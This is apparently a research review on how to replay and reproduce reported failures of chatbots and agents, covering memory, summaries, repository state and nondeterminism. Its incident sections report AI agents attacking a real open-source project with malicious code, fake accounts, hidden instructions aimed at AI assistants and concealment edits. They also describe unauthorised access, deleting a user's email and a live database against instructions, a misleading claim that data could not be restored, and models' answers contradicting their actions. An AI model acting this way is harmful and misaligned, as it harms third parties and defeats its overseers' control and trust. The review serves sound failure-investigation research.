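| One message | 91.7% | 84.2% |
| Several turns | 55.4% | 47.4% |

The rejected suggestion lowers accuracy by about eight points in either format, so a condensed prompt still shows this effect if the reporter includes the suggestion. Spreading the task over several turns lowers accuracy by another 36 or 37 points, and condensing removes that effect no matter what the reporter includes.

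### Pasting the whole transcript

A reporter can avoid choosing what to include by pasting the entire conversation into one message, which also keeps the model's earlier replies. This worked very well in one experiment. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave Google's open model Gemma 3 27B unsolvable number puzzles and kept telling it that its answers were wrong. By the eighth turn, more than 70% of its replies contained strong expressions of distress, such as frantic apologies and statements that it was giving up.

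When the researchers pasted the full history into a single message, the rate at the same stage was 77%. They also tried keeping the ordinary conversation format but replacing each of the model's earlier replies with a short note. By the fifth turn, only about 14% of replies showed strong distress, compared with about 80% when the model could read its earlier replies. A reporter who listed only the user's complaints, without the model's answers, would have lost most of the effect.

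However, models don't always respond to a pasted transcript as they would to the original conversation. In *KnowMT-Bench* (2025), models gave more accurate facts when the earlier turns and the last question were combined into one long prompt than when they were presented as a conversation. In an example from *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), a model fails to correct "The answer is 3" as an answer to "1 + 1" when the error is in its own reply, but corrects it when the same words are in the user's message. Pasting can therefore hide some failures, which is consistent with the earlier experiments on speaker labels.

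### How much a condensed replay proves

If a condensed prompt fails, the company has confirmed a weakness and gained a short test for it. The weakness may differ from the one in the report, because the reporter changed the wording, but it still needs attention. If the condensed prompt passes, the original report may still be true. Laban and colleagues recommend that a user whose conversation has gone wrong gather the requirements into one instruction and start again, so a reviewer who condenses a reported conversation may be testing that remedy rather than the reported failure.

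Suppose, with invented numbers, that a report is equally likely to be genuine or false, and that a false report never reproduces. A genuine failure recurs in half of replays with its full context. Condensing the conversation into one prompt leaves that rate unchanged for half of genuine failures and lowers it to 2% for the rest. After ten replays without the failure, the chance that the report is genuine is still 29% if the replays used the condensed prompt, but about 0.1% if they used the full context.

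The 29% depends mainly on how many failures still occur when the conversation is condensed into one prompt. If nine in ten did, the figure would fall to about 8%, and a company could reasonably close many reports after a condensed test. The *DailySafe* results suggest that the share may be high for failures caused by overlooking a fact. It is probably much lower when the model's own earlier replies misled it, which may be what happened in the epilepsy conversation.

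## Experiments on agents' files, memory and summaries

An agent's failure can depend on a file that an earlier task changed or a note the agent saved a month ago. These may never appear in the conversation, so a condensed version of it could miss them. Researchers have tested for this dependence by giving agents the same request with different starting files, summaries or notes.

### Files left by earlier work

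A coding agent's changes stay in the repository (the folder that holds a project's code) after the conversation ends, and the next task starts from them. In *ChainSWE*, Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this using 100 chains of related bugs from 54 Python projects, with nearly all the chains three bugs long. The agent worked on each bug in a new conversation and received the same bug report in both conditions. The repository contained either the correct human fixes for the earlier bugs or whatever the agent's own earlier attempts had left there.

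Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started from the human fixes and 36.5% when they started from their own. These are averages over seven models, each tested with three ways of managing its context, and all 21 combinations did worse when starting from their own fixes. The table shows how often GPT-5.5 succeeded at each point in a three-bug chain, including a third condition in which it also kept the conversation from the earlier bugs.

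| Starting point | First bug | Second bug | Third bug |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human fixes, new conversation | 61.2% | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| Agent's own changes, new conversation | 62.5% | 40.5% | 28.2% |
| Agent's own changes, same conversation | 61.9% | 44.7% | 37.8% |

The three rates are almost equal for the first bug, which is a useful check because there are no earlier changes to inherit. The top row also rules out the explanation that later bugs are harder.

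Jin and colleagues then looked at individual failures on the second and third bugs, using the agents that kept their full working history within each bug. Of 663 failures with inherited changes, 318 (48%) became successes when the same model started from the human fixes. Some of these could be due to chance, but comparing average failure rates gives a similar estimate. On the second bug, inherited changes raised these agents' failure rate from 35.7% to 60.7%, so about 41% of the failures with inherited changes were extra. Counting the individual failures that became successes gives 43% for the same bug.

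In one chain from the MONAI project, the human fix for an early bug changed five files, but the agent edited only the two named in the bug report. On a later bug, the agent made the correct change to the right file, and a test still failed because the earlier changes to the other three files were missing. The same code could have passed in a repository that had those changes. Where the researchers could trace an inherited failure to a single file, missing edits outnumbered unnecessary ones by roughly nine to one. Bug reports are unlikely to mention missing edits.

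A reviewer who gave the same bug report to a fresh agent working on the project's official code would therefore miss roughly half of these failures. The reviewer would need the files to reproduce them, because the conversation at the start of the task contained only the bug report.

### Summaries that replace the history

When software compacts an agent's context repeatedly, each new summary builds on the last, so a mistake in one can stay for the rest of the session. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, studied this in AppWorld, a test environment of simulated apps. At 590 points where the software had summarised the context, they restored the apps' state and continued the task both from the new summary and from the text the agent had just before the summary was made. They ran three to five continuations from each, with up to five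 actions per continuation.

On the first action, agents working from the summary ran into 0.108 more errors per run. They also repeated more of their earlier actions, especially from the second step onwards. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that nobody measured whether the rebuilt states matched the originals, though both sets of continuations used the same rebuilding process.

Five actions are too few to show whether the task fails. On 168 complete tasks, the model MiniMax-M3 succeeded 85.7% of the time without compaction and 71.4% with compaction using the summary instructions from OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. The share of tasks it solved in both of two runs fell by 17.9 percentage points, while the share it solved at least once fell by 10.7. Compaction therefore made the model fail some tasks only some of the time, so even if such a failure is replayed perfectly, the model will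 often complete the task.

In a second study, *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations*, the same team (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) followed tasks to the end. From each of 197 points, they ran nine continuations with the summary and nine without it. The summary lowered the success rate at 47 points, though a difference of one or two runs in nine could easily be chance. It lowered success by more than 50 percentage points at only 11 of the 197. Even in the 15 runs that had originally failed, 43 of the 67 summaries made no difference and four made success more likely.

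This gives a rough idea of how much a reviewer loses by replaying the full log instead of the summary. The loss is usually small or zero, but at about one compaction in eighteen, the full log would remove most of the cause of the failure. The reviewer can't tell in advance which compactions these are. Twelve of the 15 failed runs contained at least one summary that lowered the success rate, which is a fairly good reason to keep the summaries when investigating a failed session.

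### Mistakes earlier in the same session

An agent's own mistakes also stay in its context. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a model received a list of words, each with a number. It was then given one word per turn and had to add that word's number to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the result doesn't just reflect old errors carried forward.

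Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Every history had the same number of turns, so length can't explain the decline. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 were almost perfectly accurate after a history with no mistakes, but their accuracy also fell as the share of mistakes rose.

However, the effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering. Their accuracy stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning didn't refer to those answers. Since most leading models now reason this way, the effect may be much weaker in current agents than in the 2025 models that showed it.

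Sinha and colleagues also read descriptions of failed runs on three more realistic agent benchmarks. They estimate that something similar happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld. They did not repeat the runs, so these estimates have the weakness that Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn about.

Full-context replay would preserve this kind of failure, because the replayed text includes the mistakes. A reviewer would lose the failure by correcting the earlier answers, or by restarting the task and letting the agent make different mistakes. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that agents repeated a failure in 68% of complete re-runs, and in 81% of runs that kept the recorded steps up to a chosen point.

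### Notes saved from another conversation

Information stored in memory during one conversation can affect a later conversation that never mentions it. Some products store memory as facts about the user on the company's servers, while coding and personal agents often keep it in plain text files. *Bad Memory* (2026) tested two agent systems with four models and found that outside content rarely got an agent to overwrite its own trusted files, but harmful content already in those files could affect later sessions.

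*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models in OpenClaw and a similar agent called Hermes-Agent. In one of its 1,600 tasks, a user insists that throwing belongings away is never correct and describes a method called Sentimental Archiving for keeping everything. The agent saves this as the user's preference. The researchers then delete the conversation and open a new one, in which the user asks for a decluttering guide for a client. The agent tells the client to catalogue every item under Sentimental Archiving.

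The later answers relied on the user's claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it, and in 35.6% of runs where it hadn't. The rate was higher for saved claims in all 32 combinations of model and agent. But the agents chose what to save, so the two groups of runs may differ in other ways. For example, agents might be more likely to save convincing claims, which might also be more likely to influence later answers without a note.

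Some of the difference seems to come from the notes. When Mao and colleagues edited the saved notes of agents running MiniMax-M3, failures in the same subject area fell from 36.3% to 30.3% in Hermes-Agent and from 37.9% to 31.6% in OpenClaw. These drops are much smaller than the 32.5-point gap between the two groups, though editing a note may not remove all of its influence. A strong instruction not to save the claim reduced failures to the level of runs with no saved note.

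In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) wrote conversations in which a user expresses a misconception. They then asked the model a related question with no history, with the full conversation, or with the notes that a commercial memory system had extracted from it. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 switched to the wrong answer that the misconception favoured, on questions it could answer correctly when asked alone.

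| What GPT-5.2 read before the question | Moral questions | Science and medicine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| The full earlier conversation | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| Notes from Zep | 18.1% | 3.7% |
| Notes from MemOS | 34.3% | 2.6% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 41.2% | 3.5% |

On moral questions, the model failed about seven times as often with Mem0's notes as with the whole conversation, even though the notes averaged only 47 tokens. The full conversation included the assistant's objections to the misconception, but Mem0 tended to keep the user's claim and drop the objections. In a separate comparison, the objections made almost no difference to the failure rate with Mem0, which was 43.7% when the assistant had supported the user and 42.1% when it had pushed back. The rate fell to 6.9% when the user had accepted the correction.

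For a product with this kind of memory, a replay has to include the notes as the model received them. Restoring the entire earlier conversation instead would miss most of the failures, and so would pasting in the visible text of the later conversation. On science and medicine questions, the failure rates were so low in every condition that the choice of replay hardly matters.

Accurate notes can also cause failures. In a small test in *Memadapter* (2026), adding true and relevant memories cut accuracy from 96.0% to 77.3%, and every answer that changed from correct to wrong followed the memory.

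Restoring only the note that looks responsible may not be enough to reproduce a failure. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20 developer tasks in which following a previously saved note could expose passwords. They then added up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated, routine notes. Exposures became more common in all seven combinations of model and agent software they tested. The numbers are small, however. GPT-5.4's rate levelled off at 10% (two of the 20 tasks) in OpenClaw and reached 30% in another agent, SecLaw.

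In their office-assistant tests, Al-Tawaha and colleagues compared each reply with one from an agent without memory. After long use, memory systems that searched widely through old material caused violations on about 30% to 50% of requests in two invented workplaces. These figures are probably too high. Human reviewers agreed with only 81 of the 161 violations that the automated judge had attributed to memory. The researchers had also picked requests that caused trouble in a pilot run, and they counted violations that memory caused but not those it prevented.

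### When leaving out state makes failures more common

Memory and conversation history often help agents. In ChainSWE, GPT-5.5 fixed 37.8% of the bugs that came third in a sequence when it kept the earlier conversation, and 28.2% when it started a new conversation with the same files. A reviewer who restored the files but not the conversation would therefore see GPT-5.5 fail more often than it originally did. The other six models gained little or nothing from keeping the conversation.

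Bensal and colleagues also tested users whose stored beliefs were correct. When given notes from a memory system, models correctly answered 72% to 87% of the moral questions they had got wrong without the notes, and 38% to 43% of the science questions. Removing the notes would bring back most of the moral errors.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), placing a matching user profile directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 points across 14 models. The increase was smaller when 32,000 tokens of conversation separated the profile from the question. A reviewer who restored the profile but not the conversation could therefore find more failures than the user would have encountered. The effect also varies by model. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found no increase from user context in GPT 5.1.

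Min and colleagues found a case where agents did better with only the most recent messages than with the full history. At the last step of a task, with a limit of 2,000 tokens, agents correctly stopped in 77.2% of samples when they read only the most recent messages, 66.6% when they read the full history, and 44.6% when they read a summary.

A replay that fails too often could mislead the company into confirming a false report, or into trying to fix a problem in the model that the product's memory normally prevents. But it won't cause a reviewer to reject a genuine report.

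### How closely the tests resemble real use

The memory experiments with OpenClaw and Hermes-Agent are probably the closest to deployed agents, because they use software that people run, with its normal way of saving notes. But the users are scripted, and the researchers wrote the follow-up questions so that the saved claim could matter. Most questions a real user asks will have nothing to do with any particular note.

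In ChainSWE, a faulty fix always goes into the repository and the next task builds on it. A real development team would normally review the code first and catch some of these faults, so the drop could be smaller. But real agents may work on the same code for months rather than for three bugs, which could make the drop larger. Jin and colleagues also kept only chains in which another model could solve more than half the bugs when starting from the human fixes. This leaves out many bugs that agents would fail to fix from any starting point. In a less selected set, inherited files would probably explain a smaller share of failures.

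The compaction tests differ from real use in two ways that have opposite effects. In the comparison of complete tasks, the software summarised the context whenever it passed about 4,000 tokens, far below what current models can read, so agents lost their history much more often than they would in most products. But AppWorld lets an agent look up almost anything it has forgotten by querying the apps again. The agent can't recover a user's instruction not to delete something that way, unless the software has kept the original messages somewhere the agent will look.

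The choice of agent software can matter as much as the model. In tests by Mao and colleagues, GLM-5.1 relied on the user's earlier claim in 69.6% of runs in Hermes-Agent and 20.7% in OpenClaw. It also saved the claim more than twice as often in Hermes-Agent. A reviewer who tests the same model in different agent software might not reproduce a failure, because the agent might never write the note that caused it.

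## Incidents in deployed chatbots and agents

In all of those tests, researchers chose the files, notes and histories in advance, but investigators of a real incident have to work with whatever records survive. Few organisations have published an attempt to reproduce such an incident. The most thorough comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, after an agent in one of its own tests attacked strangers on the live internet in July 2026. The agent wasn't a deployed product, but its targets were real people who hadn't agreed to take part.

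### The attack on an open-source project

AISI tested how well agents could break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data, an exercise known as capture the flag. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of those runs took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking, so the conditions were more permissive than those available to the public.

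In the worst case, Mythos 5 proposed a change containing malicious code to a stranger's open-source project. It created several fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting the change and left hidden instructions for any AI coding assistant that might read them. After someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, which draws on reporting by Reuters, identifies the challenger as a student in Texas and adds that the agent tried to discredit him from a second account. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

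Much of the context this attack depended on was not in the challenge text. By the time the agent was ready to submit the code, GitHub, the site that hosts the project, had suspended two of the agent's accounts but left a third working. The agent had also posted a fake bug report asking the maintainer to run a harmful command. If GitHub had suspended the third account too, the same agent with the same instructions might have been unable to submit the code.

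Some of the state was on GitHub itself, where one agent left public messages telling others working on the challenge how to reuse its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them. AISI and GitHub have since removed this material, so agents in a rerun on the live site would no longer find what those later agents found.

### Resuming the run from an edited summary

In October, AISI (2026) published an investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour, which Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) describe in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They took the run at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code and compacted everything before it into a summary, using the same process as the original test. They then gave Mythos 5 the summary and let it continue the task. Another model simulated the tools and the internet, basing its responses on the original record,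 so nothing Mythos 5 did reached the outside world.

The researchers also wrote sixteen edits to the summary, each stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise or that the agent was on the real internet. One edit put the maintainer outside the authorised targets. Another warned that tampering with the project would affect real people. A third noted that nothing in the simulated network used the software, so the attack couldn't lead to the hidden data. They ran 25 samples with no edits, 25 with two, and so on up to sixteen, choosing the edits at random.

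Adding more edits did not change how often Mythos 5 continued the attack. With all sixteen edits, it did so in 25 out of 25 samples, which puts the true rate above about 86% with 95% confidence. The researchers then added a section telling the agent not to attack and to reverse what it had already done. It still continued the attack in 3 of 25 samples. They note that such an instruction would normally come from the system prompt or the user, and that putting it in a summary may have weakened it.

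The "continued" category is fairly broad because it includes preparing a harmful action as well as attempting or completing one. Even so, 3 in 25 is a worrying rate for an agent that has just read an instruction not to attack, and a strict confirmation rule would exclude it. If the true rate is 12%, ten replays have a 72% chance of producing the failure at least once, but less than a 1% chance of producing it five times.

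The attack continued even after Järviniemi and colleagues replaced wording that could have misled the agent. The agent's own summary had called real people "personas" and misleadingly described parts of their world as simulated. Every replay used the replacement wording, including those with no other edits, so the misleading words were not needed to keep the attack going, though they may have helped to start it.

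The researchers left the plan of attack in the history. Even the edited summary describes the fake bug report and lists the malicious code change among the next steps. An agent may follow a ranked to-do list just because it is there, and a replay without the list could have tested this. In the published replays, adding true facts to the history made no difference, but those replays don't identify which part of the history led the agent to continue the attack.

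This replay restored less than full-context replay would. The summary was new and edited, and the original agent may have had much more of its recent work in context. The researchers also did not restore the agent's virtual machine, because the simulator generated the responses instead. They could still show that the behaviour recurs reliably from roughly the same starting point.

### The same summary with a question at the end

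Järviniemi and colleagues also gave Mythos 5 the same summaries but, instead of letting it continue the task, asked whether attacking the maintainer would harm a real person and whether it was in scope. With few edits, the model usually failed to answer correctly. After about four edits, it answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, and it did so more often as the edits increased. When it resumed the task from the same summaries, it attacked the maintainer as before.

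The model read the same summary both times and only what came after it differed, so missing history doesn't explain this contrast. To reproduce what an agent did, a reviewer has to let the agent act. A reviewer who restored a run's entire context but only asked the agent whether it would harm anyone could get a correct and reassuring answer and miss the failure.

Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also frequently attacked in situations where they answered that attacking would cause harm. The size of the gap between the models' answers and their actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 but slight or absent in the rest. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked, though the researchers suspect this is partly because it recognised more often that someone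 might be testing its behaviour.

The answers also changed during a run. In the 25 runs with all sixteen edits, the researchers repeated their questions after every turn. As the attack went on, Mythos 5 answered more often that the maintainer was simulated and that attacking would help with the task. New evidence doesn't seem to explain the change. Claude Opus 5 reviewed the tool results and judged that in 18 runs they counted against any link between the maintainer and the exercise, in six they were neutral, and in one they supported a link.

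That is the investigation's clearest evidence that earlier context matters, because the question stayed the same while the run before it grew longer. But the evidence concerns the model's answers rather than its actions, and it doesn't separate the effect of the run's length from that of its content, which included the model's own reasoning. The model's answers often relied on weak arguments. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was invented, although many human programmers keep such files. These arguments became more frequent as the attack continued.

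Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5 engages in "motivated reasoning", meaning that it tends to reason towards whichever conclusion lets it finish the task. They have no access to its training details and describe their evidence for the underlying cause as indirect. The cause matters less to a reviewer than the fact that an agent can explain its own conduct differently depending on when someone asks.

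Even a record of the agent's reasoning can mislead. Developers often show a summary of the reasoning rather than the full text, and between 15% and 45% of the summarised transcripts, depending on the model, contained a refusal to continue. A refusal also appeared in the original attack. The researchers think a separate summarising model wrote these refusals. Someone who skimmed such a summary could conclude that the agent had refused a task it was carrying out.

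### Giving the challenge to a fresh agent

Järviniemi and colleagues don't report replaying the last message alone. It isn't obvious what that message would be for this kind of agent, because AISI's staff wrote the challenge and nearly everything after it was the agent's own actions, tool results and summaries. The nearest equivalent to final-prompt replay would be giving the challenge to a fresh agent with the same tools. A reviewer who pasted it into an ordinary chat window would learn even less, because a chatbot without tools can't submit code.

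AISI had already run roughly that experiment by starting Mythos 5 from the challenge 43 times. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in nine of those runs (21%). The most serious attack occurred in one (2.3%). If 2.3% were the true rate, ten fresh runs would miss that attack nearly four times in five. When the researchers instead resumed from the summary with all sixteen edits, the agent continued the attack in every sample.

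That comparison makes the attack look strongly dependent on earlier state, but it overstates the case for restoring that state. The researchers resumed the run when the attack was already under way, so part of the difference arises because an agent in the middle of an attack is more likely to continue it than a fresh agent is to start one. Resuming from several earlier points would show when the attack became more likely, and perhaps why.

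The 2.3% is also very rough. One case in 43 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 12%, and even that range assumes that the runs were independent. They weren't, because agents picked up one another's accounts. AISI was also comparing two versions of the simulated network. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. Agents also took unsanctioned actions in runs with correct instructions, so the mistake doesn't explain all of these actions.

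AISI later built 100 simulated challenges to see how often models would begin such an attack. Each challenge had a clearly stated target and started with a summary of earlier failed attempts. The table shows how often the models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason that appeared in their reasoning when they didn't.

| Model | Samples | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
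| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

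GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in these 500 samples, but it often continued the attack when it resumed from the summary of Mythos 5's run. Opus 5 behaved much the same way. Inheriting an attack in progress therefore seems to strongly affect these models' behavior. However, the two tests used different scenarios, and preparing an attack counted as a failure only in the resumed run.

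Mythos 5's 60% rate is far higher than the rate in the original runs. The summaries of failed attempts may have pushed the model towards more extreme methods, and AISI suspects that near-impossible tasks have this effect. But the cause is uncertain, because every version of the test included those summaries and the scenarios differed from the original challenge in other ways.

The last column of the table matters for reproducing failures. When Mythos 5 held back, it was mostly because something blocked it, such as a sign-up page it couldn't get past. A replay in which an account or email service doesn't work could therefore make the model look safe. The original failure may have depended partly on the agent being able to get into a particular website.

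A simulation can also fail to reproduce an incident because the model recognises that it is in a simulation. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of samples, so Järviniemi and colleagues left the model out of their main analysis of the incident. Mythos 5 rarely did this, which makes its results easier to interpret. Newer Claude models attacked less but also suspected more often that they were in an alignment test, so the researchers can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

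### A connection that nobody had noticed

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet, so any attack on what looked like a practice target could reach a real system.

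In these cases, a network setting turned permitted behaviour into a harmful failure. A reviewer could restore every word the model had read, run the model in a properly sealed environment, and watch it attack a simulated target as instructed. The transcript might look almost the same as the original, but this run would not be a failure. Only full-state replay would reveal the problem, and nobody should run that on a live network, so the investigators had to examine the connection.

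### Deleted email and a deleted database

Users of commercial agents have reported similar problems, though with much weaker evidence. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, described on X how her OpenClaw agent began deleting her email. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. It had followed these instructions on a small test inbox. By her account, her much larger real inbox triggered a compaction that dropped the instruction to wait. The agent kept going despite her messages telling it to stop, and she had to run to the computer to halt it.

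Final-prompt replay could easily have missed this failure. If a reviewer had sent Yue's original request to a fresh session, the instruction to wait would have been in the agent's context again, and the agent would probably have obeyed it, as it had on the test inbox. Sending only her last message, an order to stop, would have revealed nothing because a fresh agent would not have been doing anything. Full-context replay would have needed the compacted text rather than the chat that Yue could see.

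Yue's explanation is plausible, since compaction also made agents less reliable in controlled tests. But she doesn't appear to have published the summary, and no one seems to have rerun the task with the instruction put back. The larger inbox also gave the agent more chances to go wrong. A few runs on the same inbox, with and without the instruction in the summary, would have distinguished these explanations.

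In July 2025, an agent made by the coding company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was using the agent to build an app. He had told it to make no further changes. The database held records on more than a thousand executives and companies. The agent then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried and succeeded. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones.

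The failure in Lemkin's case depended on at least two parts of the state, the freeze on changes from earlier in the conversation and the agent's permission to alter live data. A replay that left out the freeze would make the deletion look like a mistake rather than disobedience. A fresh session with only Lemkin's last message would have had neither the freeze nor his database. After Replit separated the databases, restoring the conversation in the updated product would not have reproduced the loss either, even if the model was just as likely to issue the same command.

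No one appears to have independently replayed the deletion. Much of the public discussion focused on the agent's written claim that it had panicked. That claim is weak evidence of the cause because the agent produced it after the deletion, in reply to an accusing question. AISI's experiments also show how much a model's answers can differ from its actions, even when both follow the same history.

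### Long conversations with chatbots

For chatbots, the best evidence from a company is OpenAI's August 2025 statement that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The statement deserves weight because OpenAI had access to records of its own product that outsiders lack. But OpenAI didn't publish failure rates for short and long conversations, or a comparison of how the chatbot responded to the same message with and without the earlier conversation.

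The lawsuits contain more detail, but their claims are allegations. In the same month, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts over months of conversation. OpenAI denies responsibility and responded in court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that the complaint quoted the chats selectively.

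Replaying one of the final messages in a fresh session wouldn't settle that dispute. If ChatGPT responded with a crisis line, OpenAI could call the response typical, and the parents could object that the fresh session lacked months of conversation. Both sides rely on the surrounding messages, but neither appears to have published a replay that includes them.

### How often such incidents happen

These failures look far more common in some cases than in others. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in about a fifth of its runs. After its own incidents, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and a second scan, using Claude, found the same four incidents and no others as severe. That is about one incident per 120 million transcripts, but in most transcripts the model had little opportunity to attack a real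 system, while AISI's agents had a difficult hacking task, open internet access and no filters.

An earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts found only three of the four incidents, because the search used to collect the transcripts had missed a set of runs with internet access. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic also concluded that its usual monitoring would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's conduct in one incident, because the model's reasoning presented its actions as acceptable. AISI noticed the attack on the open-source project only because its security team saw unusual traffic leaving a test machine.

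Neither figure estimates what share of reported failures depend on state. A list of public incidents can't provide that estimate either, because cases become public for reasons such as unusual severity, a lawsuit, or a victim with a large following. Counting sessions can also split up a single case. Security researchers at Cisco Talos reported in August 2026 that the misuse they found was spread over several sessions.

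## How exactly a recorded run can be replayed

Full-state replay requires a reviewer to restore everything that affected the agent, but something usually still differs from the original run. AISI's replays, for instance, used a simulated internet instead of the real one. Several studies published in 2026 measured how closely a replay can match the original. A reviewer can often restore enough to learn how likely a failure is to happen again, but seldom enough to make a live model repeat it word for word.

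### Why the same text gets different replies

A model writes a reply one token at a time, choosing each one based on probabilities it calculates. Even at temperature zero, when the software always takes the most likely token, the same prompt often produces different replies. This happens because servers process many customers' requests together in batches, and the batch can affect the arithmetic behind the probabilities.

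Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. If a machine kept only three significant digits, adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right would give 1,000, because the machine would round 1,004 down each time. Adding the two fours first would give 1,010. According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a change in the size or shape of a batch can change how the hardware groups its sums. The same batch may give the same result every time, but a customer can't choose which other requests share it. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the reply then builds on that token.

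*GYROval* (2026) describes a test in which Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, ran a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. When the company switched to software whose sums don't depend on the batch, all 1,000 replies were identical. Settings that make replies repeatable cut a server's output by roughly a third, and hosted services currently don't guarantee identical replies. *BlockLock* (2026) proposes fixing the batch size and protecting only the requests that need to be repeatable. However, a company would need such a system in place when the failure happened, because turning it on afterwards would make the replays match one another but not necessarily the original.

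Some models can't be run at temperature zero. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which tested models on an economics exam, notes that OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5 models don't support the setting, while DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts it but ignores it. Setting a seed, the number that starts a random sequence, may not help either. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp re-sent three requests to a hosted model with the same seed, they could compare four pairs of replies, and none matched. On a server they controlled, all 34 calls matched. The hosted service may have discarded the seed.

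Small differences matter more for agents, because each action changes what the agent sees next. Gonuguntla (*The Replay Gap*, 2026) restarted two coding agents partway through their own runs, each with its original model at temperature zero. One agent departed from its original actions in about half of the restarts, and the other in more than 90%. The restored environment probably didn't cause this, since it passed her checks for an exact match in 707 of 708 restarts. The two agents used different models and different compressed number formats, so it is unclear which difference made the second agent less repeatable.

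None of her 359 same-model restarts changed whether the agent solved its task. This is weak evidence that restarts preserve outcomes, because the agents solved at most 3% of tasks to begin with. There were few successes that a restart could turn into failures, and most failed runs were probably far from succeeding.

For most purposes, a reviewer needs the same outcome rather than the same text. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends checking for identical text only when a product or audit requires it. Anyone who needs identical text should record details such as the model and tokenizer revisions, the serving software and its version, the numerical precision, the cache state and the batch policy. Users of a hosted chatbot can see almost none of these details.

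### Models and services that change

The model may also have changed between the failure and the replay. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a cheap way to detect this by requesting a single token every hour and recording the probabilities the model assigns. The researchers monitored 189 hosted endpoints from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. All but three were on open-weight models, where users might expect more stability. One provider, Nebius AI, told the researchers that it makes changes regularly.

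*Silent Updates* (2026) points out that the model a company describes in its compliance documents may not be the one it currently serves. A reviewer who replays a report from last month may therefore be testing a different model without knowing it.

Outside services change too. In one case from Luan and colleagues, an agent originally received data from Wikipedia, but during the replay Wikipedia's server returned a "too many requests" error. An agent that gets an error instead of data may then fail in a different way.

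*Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) distinguishes live reruns from controlled replays. In a live rerun, the agent calls its tools again, so a different result could come from the agent or from the tools. In a controlled replay, the experimenter supplies fixed responses or a frozen environment. A controlled replay is better for testing whether the agent would make the same decision again, but if the product still relies on an unreliable service, a live rerun may better show what users will experience.

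### Serving every recorded response

The most repeatable way to replay a run is to reuse its saved outputs instead of calling the models and tools again. Chronicle, a tool by Chawla and Koul, saves the input and output whenever an agent calls a model, calls a tool or decides which step comes next. During a full replay, the agent's ordinary code runs again, but Chronicle supplies the saved output in place of each of those calls.

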